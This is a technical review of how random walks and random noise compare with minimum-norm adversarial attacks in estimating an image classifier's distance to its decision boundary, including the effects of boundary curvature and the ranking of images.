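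### Searching within a few random directions

Fawzi and colleagues prove a result about the length of the shortest perturbation that combines m random directions and changes the label. With m = 1, this length is the distance along a random line, and with m = D, it is the distance to the boundary.

For a linear classifier with L classes, they prove that with probability greater than 1 − 2(L + 1)δ, the length of this change lies between

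√ζ₁ · √(D/m) · d and √ζ₂ · √(D/m) · d

The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend only on m, the number of random directions, and on δ, which the user chooses. For δ = 0.05 and m of at least 250, both factors are between 0.8 and 1.3, so the length is close to √(D/m) times the boundary distance. In the worked example, using 31 random directions, about 1% of the total, would reduce the length to about 2.5, and using 768 would reduce it to 0.5. The tester still has to search for the best combination of these directions, normally with gradients.

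The guarantee is much looser for a single direction. In the worked example, with two classes and δ = 0.01, it is that the length lies between 3.6 and about 2,300 with at least 94% probability. The flat-boundary model gives a 94% range of 6.4 to 370. Most of that width reflects real variation in the length, because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary.

The result extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature κ through balls that touch the boundary from either side without crossing it. If balls of radius R fit at every boundary point, and no larger radius works everywhere, then κ = 1/R. For two classes, the condition is

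κ · d ≤ 0.2 · m / (ζ₂ · D)

The length is then still on the order of √(D/m) · d, though the constants span a slightly wider range. With more than two classes, the condition applies to each pairwise boundary close enough to affect the length.

This condition is very strict for a single direction. In the worked example, an 80% guarantee would require R to exceed four million, while opposite corners of the pixel range are only 55 apart. With 768 random directions, an R of about 6 is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still follow the √D relation.

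Experiments strongly support the √(D/m) scaling for moderate numbers of directions. Fawzi and colleagues tested four image classifiers with m from D/100 to D/4, averaging results across 1,000 images for each classifier. They divided each measured length by √(D/m) times the measured boundary distance, so a ratio of 1 is a perfect match. The average ratios were between 1.00 and 1.10. Both distances came from a search similar to DeepFool, so they are upper bounds, and errors common to both would cancel in the ratio. These averages don't include the case closest to a random walk, a single random direction.

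### Other norms and other kinds of noise

The factor is always √D for Euclidean distance and noise with no preferred direction, but other norms can give a different one. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, measure the smallest noise scale at which a chosen share of noisy copies change label. They draw the noise uniformly from a ball in the norm p, where p = 2 is the Euclidean norm and p = ∞ the maximum norm. For a linear classifier with weights w, they prove that this scale, divided by the boundary distance in the same norm, is of the order of

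D^(1/p) · ‖w‖ₚ′ / ‖w‖₂

where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. The constants depend on the chosen share, which has to be below a fixed threshold.

For the maximum norm, the factor is the sum of the absolute weights divided by their Euclidean norm. It equals √D if all the weights have the same size. If the classifier depends on only one pixel, it equals 1, because random noise changes that pixel about as much as an attack of the same size would. For randomly chosen weights, the factor is about 0.8√D, or 44 when D is 3,072.

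Franceschi and colleagues extend the result to boundaries that are only roughly flat. The boundary must lie between two parallel planes, at distances (1 − γ)d and (1 + γ)d from the image, and the bounds widen by the factors 1 − γ and 1 + γ. They call such a boundary "locally approximately flat", but it must stay between the planes over a region at least as large as the noise, whose length is usually many times the boundary distance. In the worked example, Euclidean noise that changes 1.5% of labels has a length of about 6.4, so the boundary would have to stay between the planes out to 26 times its distance from the image.

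The analysis also covers Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. For noise with covariance matrix Σ and total variance 1, the factor is ‖w‖₂/‖√Σ w‖₂. This equals √D when the noise is equal in every input value, and is smaller when the noise is stronger in directions to which the classifier is sensitive.

The same reasoning applies to a random walk. If the tester could limit the steps in the worked example to 307 directions that together include the shortest route, the median displacement would fall from 20.5 to about 6.5. A tester with label-only access doesn't know the shortest route but may be able to guess which directions matter. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start their search from a direction based on the image's spatial frequencies, and report that this starting point is closer to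 the boundary than a random one.

Franceschi and colleagues tested their predictions on VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, using 200 images for each norm. A constant they had fitted to a linear digit classifier also predicted VGG-19's robustness well. In another test, with 30,000 images, they added noise only to nearly white pixels. The noise needed to change 15% of labels was mostly between 0.5√D and 2√D times the boundary distance, but sometimes higher for images with large white areas. White pixels are often background, so the assumption that the classifier's weights are unrelated to the noise probably fails there.

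### Flipping bits at random

Networks with binary inputs show a similar gap. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) studied untrained, randomly weighted networks that classify D-bit strings into two classes, and measured distance as the number of flipped bits.

For wide ReLU networks and long strings of D bits, the nearest string with a different label is provably at least √(D/(2π ln D)) flips away on average. Flipping bits at random, without repeats, also provably takes at least a fixed fraction of D flips on average to change the label. In simulations of networks with two hidden layers, this fraction was about a third. For 784 bits, the lower bound on the average distance to the nearest label change is about 4.3 flips, while random flipping takes about 260 flips at the simulated fraction.

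De Palma and colleagues explain the difference with a rough calculation. For an input of D bits, one random flip typically changes the network's output by about 2/√D of its usual size. Random flips partly cancel, so h of them change the output by about 2√(h/D) of that size, and it takes about D/4 flips to reverse its sign. Carefully chosen flips all push the output in the same direction. Each changes it by about √(8 ln D/D) of its usual size, so about √(D/(8 ln D)) flips are enough, or about 3.8 for 784 bits.

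The proofs treat the network's outputs as jointly Gaussian, which is exact only for infinitely wide layers, but the simulations matched their predictions from about 100 bits upwards. For bits with values 0 and 1, the number of flips is the square of the Euclidean distance, so a 60-fold gap in flips is only about eightfold in Euclidean distance. This is much less than the 41.5 in the table because a bit can change only by a whole unit, so an attack can't spread a tiny change over all the inputs.

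De Palma and colleagues also trained 400 networks to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after converting each image to 784 black or white pixels. For random bit strings, the nearest label change was still close to the predicted 4.3 flips away. In a test of 20 networks, correctly classified test images were farther from the boundary, averaging 10.5 flips, while misclassified ones averaged 2.3. These distances are upper bounds because they come from a greedy search that flips the most influential bit at each step. De Palma and colleagues didn't measure random flipping on the trained networks, so the MNIST test supports their prediction about the nearest label change but doesn't test their prediction about random flips.

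### Measurements on trained networks

In an early comparison of directions, Tramèr and colleagues measured how far MNIST digits could move in a straight line before their label changed. On average, the distance was shortest in the direction of an attack, longer towards the nearest test digit of another class, and longest in a "random" direction. For their neural network, the average distance in the attack direction was 1.64.

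The experiment's random direction led from the digit to an image of uniform noise that the classifier placed in another class. That image is at a distance of about 16 from the digit, so the label had to change within that distance. For truly random directions, a flat boundary at a distance of 1.64 would give a median distance of about 68. The experiment therefore correctly finds a longer distance along the random direction, but it probably greatly understates the gap.

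Ford and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers to test whether the flat-boundary formula for a single addition of noise predicts the distance an attack will find. For each image, they found the noise level σ at which the classifier misclassified 1% of noisy copies. A flat boundary would then be 2.33σ away. They compared this distance with the shortest distance at which PGD changed the label.

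For most images, the PGD distance was close to the prediction. The CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images deviated most, with PGD distances longer than the formula predicted. Some of this excess could come from PGD missing the nearest boundary point. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so the experiment can't test the formula for images with σ above about 0.43.

Individual images can depart from the average. For one CIFAR-10 image with noise of 0.04 per value, Ford and colleagues report that the network labelled 0.21% of noisy copies "frog". They give a predicted distance of 0.081 and a PGD distance of 0.159. Their formula gives 0.115 for 0.21% and 0.081 for 2.1%, so 0.21% is probably a misprint for 2.1%.

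The other example is an ImageNet picture of a panda, with noise of 0.08 per value. Of the noisy copies, 0.1% were labelled "miniature poodle", which predicts a distance of 0.246 to that class. An attack aimed at the same class succeeded at 0.189, but an attack with no set target reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would have that label. A distance predicted from one wrong class can therefore be much larger than the distance to another.

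Ford and colleagues also use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier gets a fraction μ < ½ of noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the worked example, noise of 0.1 per value moves copies about 5.5 from the image and pushes 0.6% of them across the boundary, so at least half of the copies are within 0.25 of the boundary. The inequality does not limit the original image's distance to the boundary, which could be much larger than that of its noisy copies.

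### When large noise fails and a small change succeeds

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared random changes to images with changes along the gradient of the loss. They trained a separate network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and a selection of German traffic signs, and tested two existing ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they computed the gradient once and tried 256 step lengths between 0 and 5 along that direction.

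If any of these changes flipped the label, they took the shortest length that did so and drew 2,000 random changes from a ball with a radius of 1, 2, 5 or 10 times that length. In high dimensions, nearly all of these random changes are almost as long as the radius. They counted an image as vulnerable to noise if any of the 2,000 flipped its label.

The table gives their results for test images and ImageNet validation images. The noise columns cover only images whose predicted class the attack had changed. For the three smaller datasets, the figures are medians over pairs of neighbouring classes.

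| Dataset | Flipped by attack | Flipped by noise 2 times as long | 5 times as long | 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

Even at ten times the attack's length, few individual noise samples changed the label. For a picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 samples did, and for an aeroplane, 4 did.

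Sutton and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem for a flat boundary. If a tester draws a point uniformly from a ball of radius r around the image, where r is at least d, the probability that its label differs is at most

½ · (1 − d²/r²)^(D/2)

For 3,072 values and a radius of ten times the boundary distance, this is about one in ten million. They conclude that random noise is an extremely inefficient way to detect a nearby boundary because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with D.

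That conclusion depends on keeping the total length of the noise fixed as D grows. If the noise per value stays fixed instead, as in the formula of Ford and colleagues, the total length grows with √D and the probability of a label change doesn't fall. In the flat-boundary model, 2,000 samples have an even chance of producing at least one label change when the noise is about 16 times as long as the boundary distance for inputs with 3,072 values, and about 114 times as long for ImageNet inputs with 150,528. Noise ten times as long as the boundary distance is too short in both cases, and far too short for ImageNet.

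The CIFAR-10 result is therefore surprising because the noise flipped so many images. If the attack lengths were the true boundary distances and the boundaries were flat, noise ten times as long as the attacks would have flipped fewer than one image in 30,000, but it flipped about 40%. Much of this excess would disappear if the true distances were at most about 0.6 times the attack lengths. That is plausible for an attack that follows only the initial gradient, because Brau and colleagues found that such searches more than doubled the estimated distance on CIFAR-10.

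The two example images show the same pattern. The attack changed the cat's label at a length of 1.94, while putting the cat's noise count into the single-dose formula gives a distance of about 0.61. For the aeroplane, the attack's length was 0.39 and the formula gives about 0.20. The attack may have missed closer boundary points, or the noise may have reached more of the boundary than it would if the boundary were a single flat surface.

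Ford and colleagues found that training with noise increased the average distance to the boundary, but Sutton and colleagues found that it did little to reduce vulnerability to attacks and that strong noise lowered accuracy. When Sutton and colleagues trained with uniform noise of up to 0.1 per value, the average successful attack on test images was shorter than without noise in all nine pairs of classes they report. For aeroplanes and cars, it fell from 1.25 to 0.69.

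A difference between the attacks may explain part of this disagreement, because Sutton and colleagues followed a single gradient direction and Ford and colleagues did not. If training with noise makes that direction more accurate, the attack can reach the boundary over a shorter distance even though the boundary is no closer.

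## How the shape of the boundary affects agreement

For a flat boundary, the crossing fraction of a random walk gives the same distance as an ideal minimum-norm attack, 0.25 in the worked example. For other shapes, the two can disagree. An ideal attack returns only the distance to the nearest boundary point, but a 400-step walk ends about 11 from the image, 44 times the boundary distance, so its chance of crossing depends on the boundary over that whole region.

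### Different shapes at the same distance

The table gives calculated results for boundaries whose nearest point is always 0.25 from the image. The walks are the same as in the worked example, with 400 steps of 0.01 per value, and the results do not account for overshoot.

| Boundary | Ideal attack | Walks that cross | Distance from the crossing fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.25 | 21% | 0.25 |
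| Sphere of radius 500, curving around the image | 0.25 | 41% | 0.17 |
| Sphere of radius 500, curving away from the image | 0.25 | 9% | 0.34 |
| Cone-shaped spike, sides at 45 degrees to its axis | 0.25 | effectively none | infinite |
| Nine flat boundaries at right angles to one another | 0.25 | 88% | 0.03 |

The crossing fraction underestimates the distance if the boundary surrounds the image and overestimates it if the boundary curves away from the image. Real attacks can also fail on some shapes. A spike is hard to find if the gradient at the image doesn't point towards it, and if there are several boundaries, an attack may find one that isn't the nearest.

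### Why a slight curve matters

A spherical boundary of radius 500 is almost flat across the pixel range, whose opposite corners are only 55 apart. But it curves in all 3,071 directions along its surface, and a random walk moves in all of them at once, so the effects of this slight curvature add up.

Let κ be the boundary's average curvature over those directions, which for a sphere is one divided by its radius. Count it as positive if the boundary curves around the image and negative if it curves away. After k steps, the square of the walk's sideways displacement is about (D − 1)ks², where D is the number of input values. At that sideways distance, the curve has brought the boundary closer by about

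(D − 1)κks² / 2

For a radius of 500 and 400 steps, this is 0.12, or half the boundary distance. The walk therefore behaves like a one-dimensional walk that drifts steadily towards the boundary. With t = ks² and m = (D − 1)κ/2, the standard formula for such a walk gives a crossing fraction of

p = Φ((mt − d)/√t) + e^(2md) · Φ(−(d + mt)/√t)

If κ is zero, this reduces to the flat-boundary formula, 2Φ(−d/√t).

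The formula includes only the average curvature, so a saddle-shaped boundary that curves gently towards the image in half the directions and away in the other half gives nearly the same crossing fraction as a flat one. A tight curve in even one direction can change the crossing fraction much more. Georgiev and colleagues mention that random walks can be used to distinguish a cylinder around the image from a flat boundary. If the cylinder has a radius of 0.25 and curves in only one direction, 75% of walks cross it within 400 steps, and the flat-boundary formula gives a distance of 0.06.

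Slight curvature in the boundary is hard to see in a plot. Ford and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through an image, a noisy copy of it that the network misclassified, and the adversarial example found by an attack. In the slices they highlight, the boundary looked flat, and both misclassified points lay in the same connected region. A sphere of radius 500 would also look flat in such a slice, because it bends away from a flat plane by only 0.12 over a distance of 11.

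A better check is to compare the estimates from walks of different lengths. A flat boundary gives the same distance at any number of steps, but the sphere that curves around the image gives 0.22 after 100 steps, 0.17 after 400 and 0.06 after 1,600. A tester who has recorded the crossing times can calculate all three from one batch of walks. An estimate that falls as the walks get longer suggests that the boundary curves around the image, and one that rises suggests that it curves away from it.

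### Spikes and multiple boundaries

A spike of another class can come very close to an image without affecting random walks. Suppose the spike is a cone with sides at 45 degrees to its axis and a tip 0.25 from the image. To enter it, a walk must move at least as far along the axis as it has moved sideways. After 400 steps, it has moved about 11 sideways but typically only 0.2 along the axis. If none of 10,000 walks crossed, the tester would rule out a flat boundary closer than 0.72, even though the tip is much closer than that.

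Random walks rarely enter the spike even when it is a blunt cone. If the cone's sides are only one degree short of flat, about 3% of walks cross within 400 steps, and the formula gives a distance of about 0.42. In high dimensions, nearly all directions from the image are almost perpendicular to the cone's axis, so the cone has to be almost flat before random walks enter it often.

Several boundaries have the opposite effect. In a ten-class network, an image could have boundaries with all nine other classes, in different directions. If all nine are 0.25 away and at right angles to one another, a walk has nine nearly independent chances to cross one, and it avoids all nine only 12% of the time.

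Boundaries farther away affect the estimate less when walks are short. With one boundary at 0.25 and the other eight at 0.5, 29% of walks cross a boundary within 400 steps, which gives an estimated distance of 0.21. After 10,000 steps, almost every walk has crossed one, and the estimate falls to about 0.0001. A low step limit therefore keeps the estimate closer to the nearest boundary's distance and requires fewer label checks.

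Scher and Trügler give an example of two points at different distances from a decision boundary. The boundary is close to the first point but only in a narrow range of directions, and farther from the second but in many directions. Random noise is equally likely to change the label of either point, so a noise-based measure would give them the same score, although a minimum-norm attack would find different distances.

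### Which class a walk reaches

A walk and an attack can also find different classes. Suppose an image of a cat is 0.25 from a "dog" boundary that curves away from it and 0.35 from a "frog" boundary that curves around it, both with a radius of curvature of 500. An ideal attack finds "dog", the nearer class. If each boundary is considered separately, 9% of walks would reach "dog" within 400 steps and 21% would reach "frog". Within 1,370 steps, 18% would reach "dog" and 74% would reach "frog".

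The panda in the previous section is a real example. Noise led to "miniature poodle", but an untargeted attack found "indri" much closer.

The image at the end of the walk may not look like a frog or anything else recognizable. After 1,370 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.37 per value. Values spread evenly between black and white have a standard deviation of only 0.29, so the noise is stronger than most of the picture.

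### Measurements by Georgiev and colleagues

Georgiev and colleagues made the most direct comparison between how random walks cross the boundary and the distances found by an attack. They used four residual networks for CIFAR-10, including a wide one with 28 layers, and two convolutional networks for MNIST. They trained some versions of these networks in the ordinary way, some with added Gaussian noise, and some with attacked images. Their main results cover 1,000 test images for the wide residual network and for LeNet-5, one of the MNIST networks.

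For each image, they chose a radius r so that the network misclassified 1% of the points within r of the image, estimating this share from 10,000 random points in that ball. They then ran their usual 10,000 walks of 400 steps, scaled to a typical displacement of r. To measure distances, they made 1,000 noisy copies of the image and ran PGD on each for 400 steps, so the distances are measured from the copies rather than from the original image.

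The saturation ratio is the crossing fraction, raised to the power D/(D − 2), divided by the misclassified share of the ball. The exponent makes almost no difference for images. For a flat boundary, the ratio is about 2, because in high dimensions a walk's end point is about as likely as a random point in the ball to lie past the boundary. So if 1% of the ball is misclassified, about 1% of walks end past the boundary and, by the reflection principle, about 2% cross it at some time.

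Thin spikes raise the ratio, because walks enter and leave them easily and few end inside. A boundary that curves around the image lowers the ratio, because a walk that has crossed tends to stay across. Several flat boundaries leave the ratio at about 2, because each one increases the crossings and the misclassified share in the same proportion.

The distance measure is the median PGD distance from the noisy copies, as a percentage of the upper limit given by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Only a flat boundary reaches this limit, so a result near 100% suggests that the boundary is flat.

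By the distance measure, boundaries were flatter after training with noise or attacks in the two main networks, but the trend was unclear in the other MNIST network. The saturation ratio did not settle at the value expected for a flat boundary after either kind of training, and Georgiev and colleagues report that overall it seemed to stay "well below" that value. Training with noise consistently lowered the ratio in the main experiments. In the smaller residual networks, the ordinarily trained version had the ratio closest to the flat value.

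They concluded that defensive training flattens the boundary at large scales but leaves small "wiggles and pockets". Franken and Georgiev put it more strongly in *Robust or vulnerable*, a Lamarr Institute article for general readers: "Even robust networks have locally sharp and jagged surfaces."

### Does the evidence support jagged boundaries?

The typical measured ratio was below 2, which is evidence of a slight, smooth bend in the boundary. Spikes would raise the ratio above 2. Georgiev and colleagues describe a smooth surface that gives ratios similar to those of the defended CIFAR-10 networks, a boundary that curves gently around the image with a radius of about 12.3r.

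Part of the gap comes from the number of steps. The value of 2 for a flat boundary applies to continuous paths, and Siegmund's correction lowers it to about 1.85 for walks of 400 steps.

Georgiev and colleagues plot the ratios without listing them, but the drift formula gives a ratio of about 1.4 for their curved surface. The correction therefore explains about a quarter of the gap between 2 and 1.4. The rest is too large for step count to explain, but less curvature than they suggest would explain it. With 400 steps, a radius of about 18r would give 1.4.

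Sampling error also spreads the ratios around the flat value. With 10,000 points per image, the 1% share has a relative error of about 10%, and the crossing fraction has a relative error of 7%. Even if every boundary were flat, the ratios for individual images would vary by about 12%, and half of them would fall outside the range from 1.7 to 2.0. Sampling error could therefore explain some of the spread, but not a typical value of 1.4.

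The better evidence for spikes is a small group of images with ratios above 10, which Georgiev and colleagues left out of their main plots. These made up as much as 1.3% of images for ordinary training, 2.1% for training with attacks and 2.6% for training with noise, or about 13, 21 and 26 images out of 1,000. The difference between 13 and 21 could easily be chance, and the difference between 13 and 26 is only just larger than chance would normally produce.

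By the drift formula, a smooth boundary that curves away from the image with a radius of about 17r also gives a ratio of 10, so a ratio this high doesn't require a spike. Georgiev and colleagues prove that a high ratio implies a high maximum curvature under certain conditions, but their lower bound on the curvature grows only as the ratio to the power 1/D. For an image with D = 3,072 values, increasing the ratio from 2 to 10 raises this part of the bound by 0.05%.

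They also show a CIFAR-10 image next to an attacked version and the end point of a random walk, and take the contrast as a sign of how far spikes extend inward from the rest of the boundary. A flat boundary would produce the same contrast, because the walk's displacement would be about 82 times the distance to the boundary for images of this size.

### The effect of rescaling the radius

Georgiev and colleagues also conclude that defensive training doesn't substantially reduce a network's susceptibility to random-walk attacks. This follows only if the walks get longer as the boundary moves away. In the worked example, their method would set r to about 6 and the step size to 0.0054, and 2% of walks would cross. If training moved the boundary from a distance of 0.25 to 0.5, r and the step size would both double, and 2% of walks would still cross.

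With a fixed step size of 0.01, the same change would reduce the crossing fraction after 400 steps from 21% to 1.2%. Georgiev and colleagues found that the radius was larger on average after training with attacks, and especially after training with noise. Their networks had therefore become harder to fool with random changes of a given size. The saturation ratio did not reflect this improvement because it describes the boundary's shape, not its distance.

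The distance measure has the opposite weakness. Georgiev and colleagues calculated both measures for a boundary that bends from one direction to the other, with radii down to 15r. The distance measure never fell below 96% of its value for a flat boundary, while the ratio changed a great deal. PGD starts from noisy copies of the image that have already moved about r sideways. A gently curved boundary is about as far from those copies as a flat one with the same error rate, even though its distance from the original image can be quite different.

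If the boundary curved around the image with a radius of 12.3r, the image would be about twice as far from the boundary as the single-noise formula predicts. With a radius of 18r, it would be about 1.6 times as far. A random walk would underestimate the distance, giving about half of what an ideal attack finds at the smaller radius and about two thirds at the larger.

Georgiev and colleagues also trained one version of LeNet-5 on the end points of random walks. This raised the saturation ratio but left the distance measure about the same, so the two measures can change independently. This version was less accurate on clean images than the other versions (97.2%, compared with 99.0% for ordinary training) and the least robust in tests with attacks, noise and artificial fog.

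### Distances and curvature in many directions

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary's shape with attacks instead of random walks. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that flipped the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on up to 50 directions. They kept every changed image within the pixel range.

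Paiton and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two networks on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For the smaller network, ResNet-50, the table shows how many of the 100 images had a label change within a given distance along the first and tenth directions. These counts are calculated from the accuracies they report.

| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
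|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

Adversarial training raised the median boundary distance from slightly over 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1. In the ordinary network, the label changed within a distance of 0.25 along ten perpendicular directions for 89 of the 100 images.

Paiton and colleagues found 50 mutually perpendicular directions that reach the boundary for every image. If the boundary were a single flat surface, an exact search would find only one, because the first direction would be the shortest route to the boundary and every direction perpendicular to it would run parallel to the boundary. Nine flat boundaries, one for each other class, would allow at most nine directions. Their search is approximate, so some of the later directions may come from errors in the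 earlier ones, but 50 is strong evidence that the boundary bends or has several separate pieces near the image.

For each image and each number of directions, they then drew 100 random combinations of the directions they had found and followed each combination in a straight line to the boundary. The average distance grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of directions. They conclude that the boundary stays close to the image throughout a large subspace.

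For this average, Paiton and colleagues kept only the lines that reached the boundary within the pixel range, which were at least 40% of lines for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. A line is more likely to leave the pixel range before reaching the boundary if the boundary is far away, so leaving such lines out makes the average too short, as dropping censored walks does.

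This effect can be large. In the worked example, a 50-dimensional subspace contains the shortest route to a flat boundary 0.25 away, and half of all random directions in it lead away from the boundary and never reach it. If a tester kept only the 40% of lines with the shortest distances, their median distance would be about 2.1, which is finite and fairly modest but leaves out most of the lines.

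The exclusions may also distort the comparison between the two networks. Both were given the same images, and the ordinary network's boundary was much closer along the directions found by the search. If it were as close in the directions between those, fewer of the ordinary network's lines should have left the pixel range than the adversarially trained network's. The reported minimum shares suggest that more did, so the ordinary network's boundary was probably far away in many directions. The exclusions therefore probably understate its average distance more than the other network's, and the average along random lines may exaggerate how much adversarial training increased the distance. The distances in the table don't have this problem.

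Exclusions were more common for MNIST, where many pixels are already black or white. In six-dimensional subspaces, 90% of the ordinary network's lines reached the boundary only outside the valid pixel range.

Even so, the exclusions probably don't explain the whole result. For a single flat boundary in 50 dimensions, the median distance along the kept lines would still be about eight times the shortest distance to the boundary. But Paiton and colleagues describe the boundary as only "marginally" farther away within the subspace than at its nearest point.

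### Curvature and adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues also calculated the curvature at boundary points for 50 of the images, using versions of the networks with smooth activation functions. Every boundary point had positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others. Near the images, the ordinary network's average curvature tended to be negative, while the adversarially trained network's was closer to zero.

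Their description of the curvature's sign is ambiguous. However, they note that curvature at the nearest boundary point can be positive only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the boundary. This restriction applies to a boundary that curves around the image, so negative curvature means that the boundary bulges towards the image and curves away on all sides. By itself, this would lower the crossing fraction and make a random walk overestimate the distance.

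A boundary that is close to the image in 50 directions has the opposite effect on the crossing fraction. Both results would fit a boundary made of several pieces around the image, each bulging towards it. If the boundary has this shape, the average curvature at one point isn't enough to predict whether a walk overestimates or underestimates the distance for an ordinary network.

Adversarial training reduced the curvature most in the directions that the attacks had found. The two networks differed less in curvature in random subspaces. An attack follows the sharply curved directions, while a random walk spreads its movement over all directions. Adversarial training may therefore make attacks more reliable, by straightening the boundary where they search, without bringing the walk's estimate much closer to the true distance.

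Adversarial training also tended to put more classes near each image. In ResNet-50, it made the nearby classes more evenly mixed for eight of the ten original classes, but for only six in the larger network. With more classes nearby, a walk has more boundaries to cross, so the crossing fraction gives a shorter distance even if each boundary is flat.

Several boundaries may also help explain why the adversarially trained network of Ford and colleagues departed most from the flat-boundary formula, with PGD distances longer than predicted. If nine flat boundaries at equal distances together cause a 1% error rate in noise, each is 31% farther away than the formula predicts. But nine flat boundaries would leave the saturation ratio at about 2, so they can't explain the lower ratios that Georgiev and colleagues found, which require a boundary that gets closer as a walk moves sideways.

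A random walk and an attack can disagree even if the boundary has near-zero curvature at its nearest point. Georgiev and colleagues sampled the boundary out to a radius that, for a flat boundary, is about 24 times the boundary distance. A boundary can be flat where an attack reaches it and still curve around the image farther out, for example if the network tends to give very noisy images one particular label. A random walk would then return too short a distance even though the attack would return the right one.

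## Whether the two methods rank inputs in the same order

Testers often need to know which images lie nearest the boundary rather than their exact distances. A random walk's displacement is far longer than the true distance, but testers can still use it to find the nearest images if it overestimates every distance by roughly the same factor.

Rank correlation measures how closely two methods agree on the order of the images. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if they are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

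### Why the order can survive a large difference in length

In the flat-boundary model, every quantity a tester might record rises or falls steadily as the boundary distance increases. The table compares the worked example with a second image at a distance of 0.30.

| Quantity | Image at 0.25 | Image at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from an ideal attack | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Crossing fraction after 400 steps | 21% | 13% |
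| Median crossing time | 1,370 steps | 1,980 steps |
| Median displacement at crossing | 20.5 | 24.7 |

In all four rows, the first image is nearer the boundary. With enough walks, the rank correlation between the walk and attack lengths would be 1, although the lengths differ 82-fold.

In this model, crossing fractions can rank images by distance only if the walks use the same step size and step limit for every image. Georgiev and colleagues rescaled the walks for each image, so their crossing fractions can't rank the images by distance, but the radii they chose can.

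### How many walks the order takes

If we run a single walk from each image, the walk from the nearer image crosses the boundary first only 56% of the time, which is barely better than chance. This is because crossing times vary far more between walks from the same image than between these two images.

Batches of walks are more reliable. If the true crossing fractions are p₁ and p₂ and the tester runs N walks from each image, the standard error of the measured difference is

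√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / N]

After 400 steps, the fractions are 21.1% and 13.4%, a gap of 7.8 percentage points. With about 190 walks per image, this gap equals two standard errors, and the tester gets the order right about 98% of the time. If the tester uses the recorded crossing times in a likelihood, about 140 walks per image are enough. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of walks needed, so images at distances of 0.25 and 0.26 need about 4,100 each.

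For the original pair, 190 walks take roughly 70,000 label checks per image. The tester can use far fewer by adding noise of 0.2 per value all at once. A noisy copy lands past the boundary only half as often as a 400-step walk crosses it, but each copy needs only one label check, and about 420 copies per image separate the pair by two standard errors.

Ranking a varied batch of images is easier than ordering two images with similar distances. If the distances follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with two thirds of the images between 0.15 and 0.41, then in the flat-boundary model 100 walks of 400 steps per image would give a rank correlation above 0.95 with the true distances. Many neighbouring pairs would still be in the wrong order.

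### Step limits that make images tie

The step limit strongly affects the number of walks needed. The table gives results for the same two images, ignoring overshoot.

| Step limit | Crossing fraction at 0.25 | Crossing fraction at 0.30 | Walks per image for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04% | 0.002% | 12,000 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 630 |
| 400 | 21% | 13% | 190 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 76% | 920 |
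| 1,000,000 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 11,000 |

Small batches of walks often give exact ties between two images when the step limit is so low that hardly any walks cross the boundary, or so high that nearly all of them do. With 20 walks per image and a limit of 100 steps, about three quarters of comparisons tie because no walk from either image crosses. With a limit of a million steps, about 40% tie because every walk from both images crosses.

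No single step limit suits a batch with a wide range of distances. At 400 steps, images at distances of 1 and 2 would almost certainly both score zero. A longer limit would separate them but make the crossing fractions of the nearest images more alike. A tester can avoid this trade-off by using a long limit and recording every crossing time, because the early crossings still distinguish the nearest images. Images with no crossings have to share last place, because leaving them out of the rank correlation would hide the failure to separate them.

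### When different shapes reverse the order

The boundary's shape can make a random walk overestimate or underestimate distances without changing how it ranks the images. If every image's boundary curved around it with a radius of 500, the crossing fractions would all be too high for their distances, but they would still fall as distance rose. The ranking becomes unreliable when the shape varies from image to image.

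Suppose one image is 0.25 from a boundary that curves away from it, and another is 0.40 from a boundary that curves around it, with each boundary having a radius of curvature of 500. About 9% of walks from the first image cross within 400 steps, compared with 14% from the second. The walks therefore rank the second image as nearer, while an ideal attack correctly ranks the first as nearer. Running more walks reduces the sampling error but does not correct the order.

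Attacks also make errors that vary between images. If an attack stops at a local minimum and returns 0.40 for an image whose true distance is 0.25, it ranks that image as farther from the boundary than one it correctly measures at 0.30. Errors in either method could therefore cause a low rank correlation between walks and a real attack.

### Direct comparisons

A brief literature search found no study that ran plain random walks and a minimum-norm attack from the same inputs and reported a correlation between the results. Georgiev and colleagues ran both random walks and PGD, but they summarised the results separately and started the PGD searches from noisy copies of the inputs.

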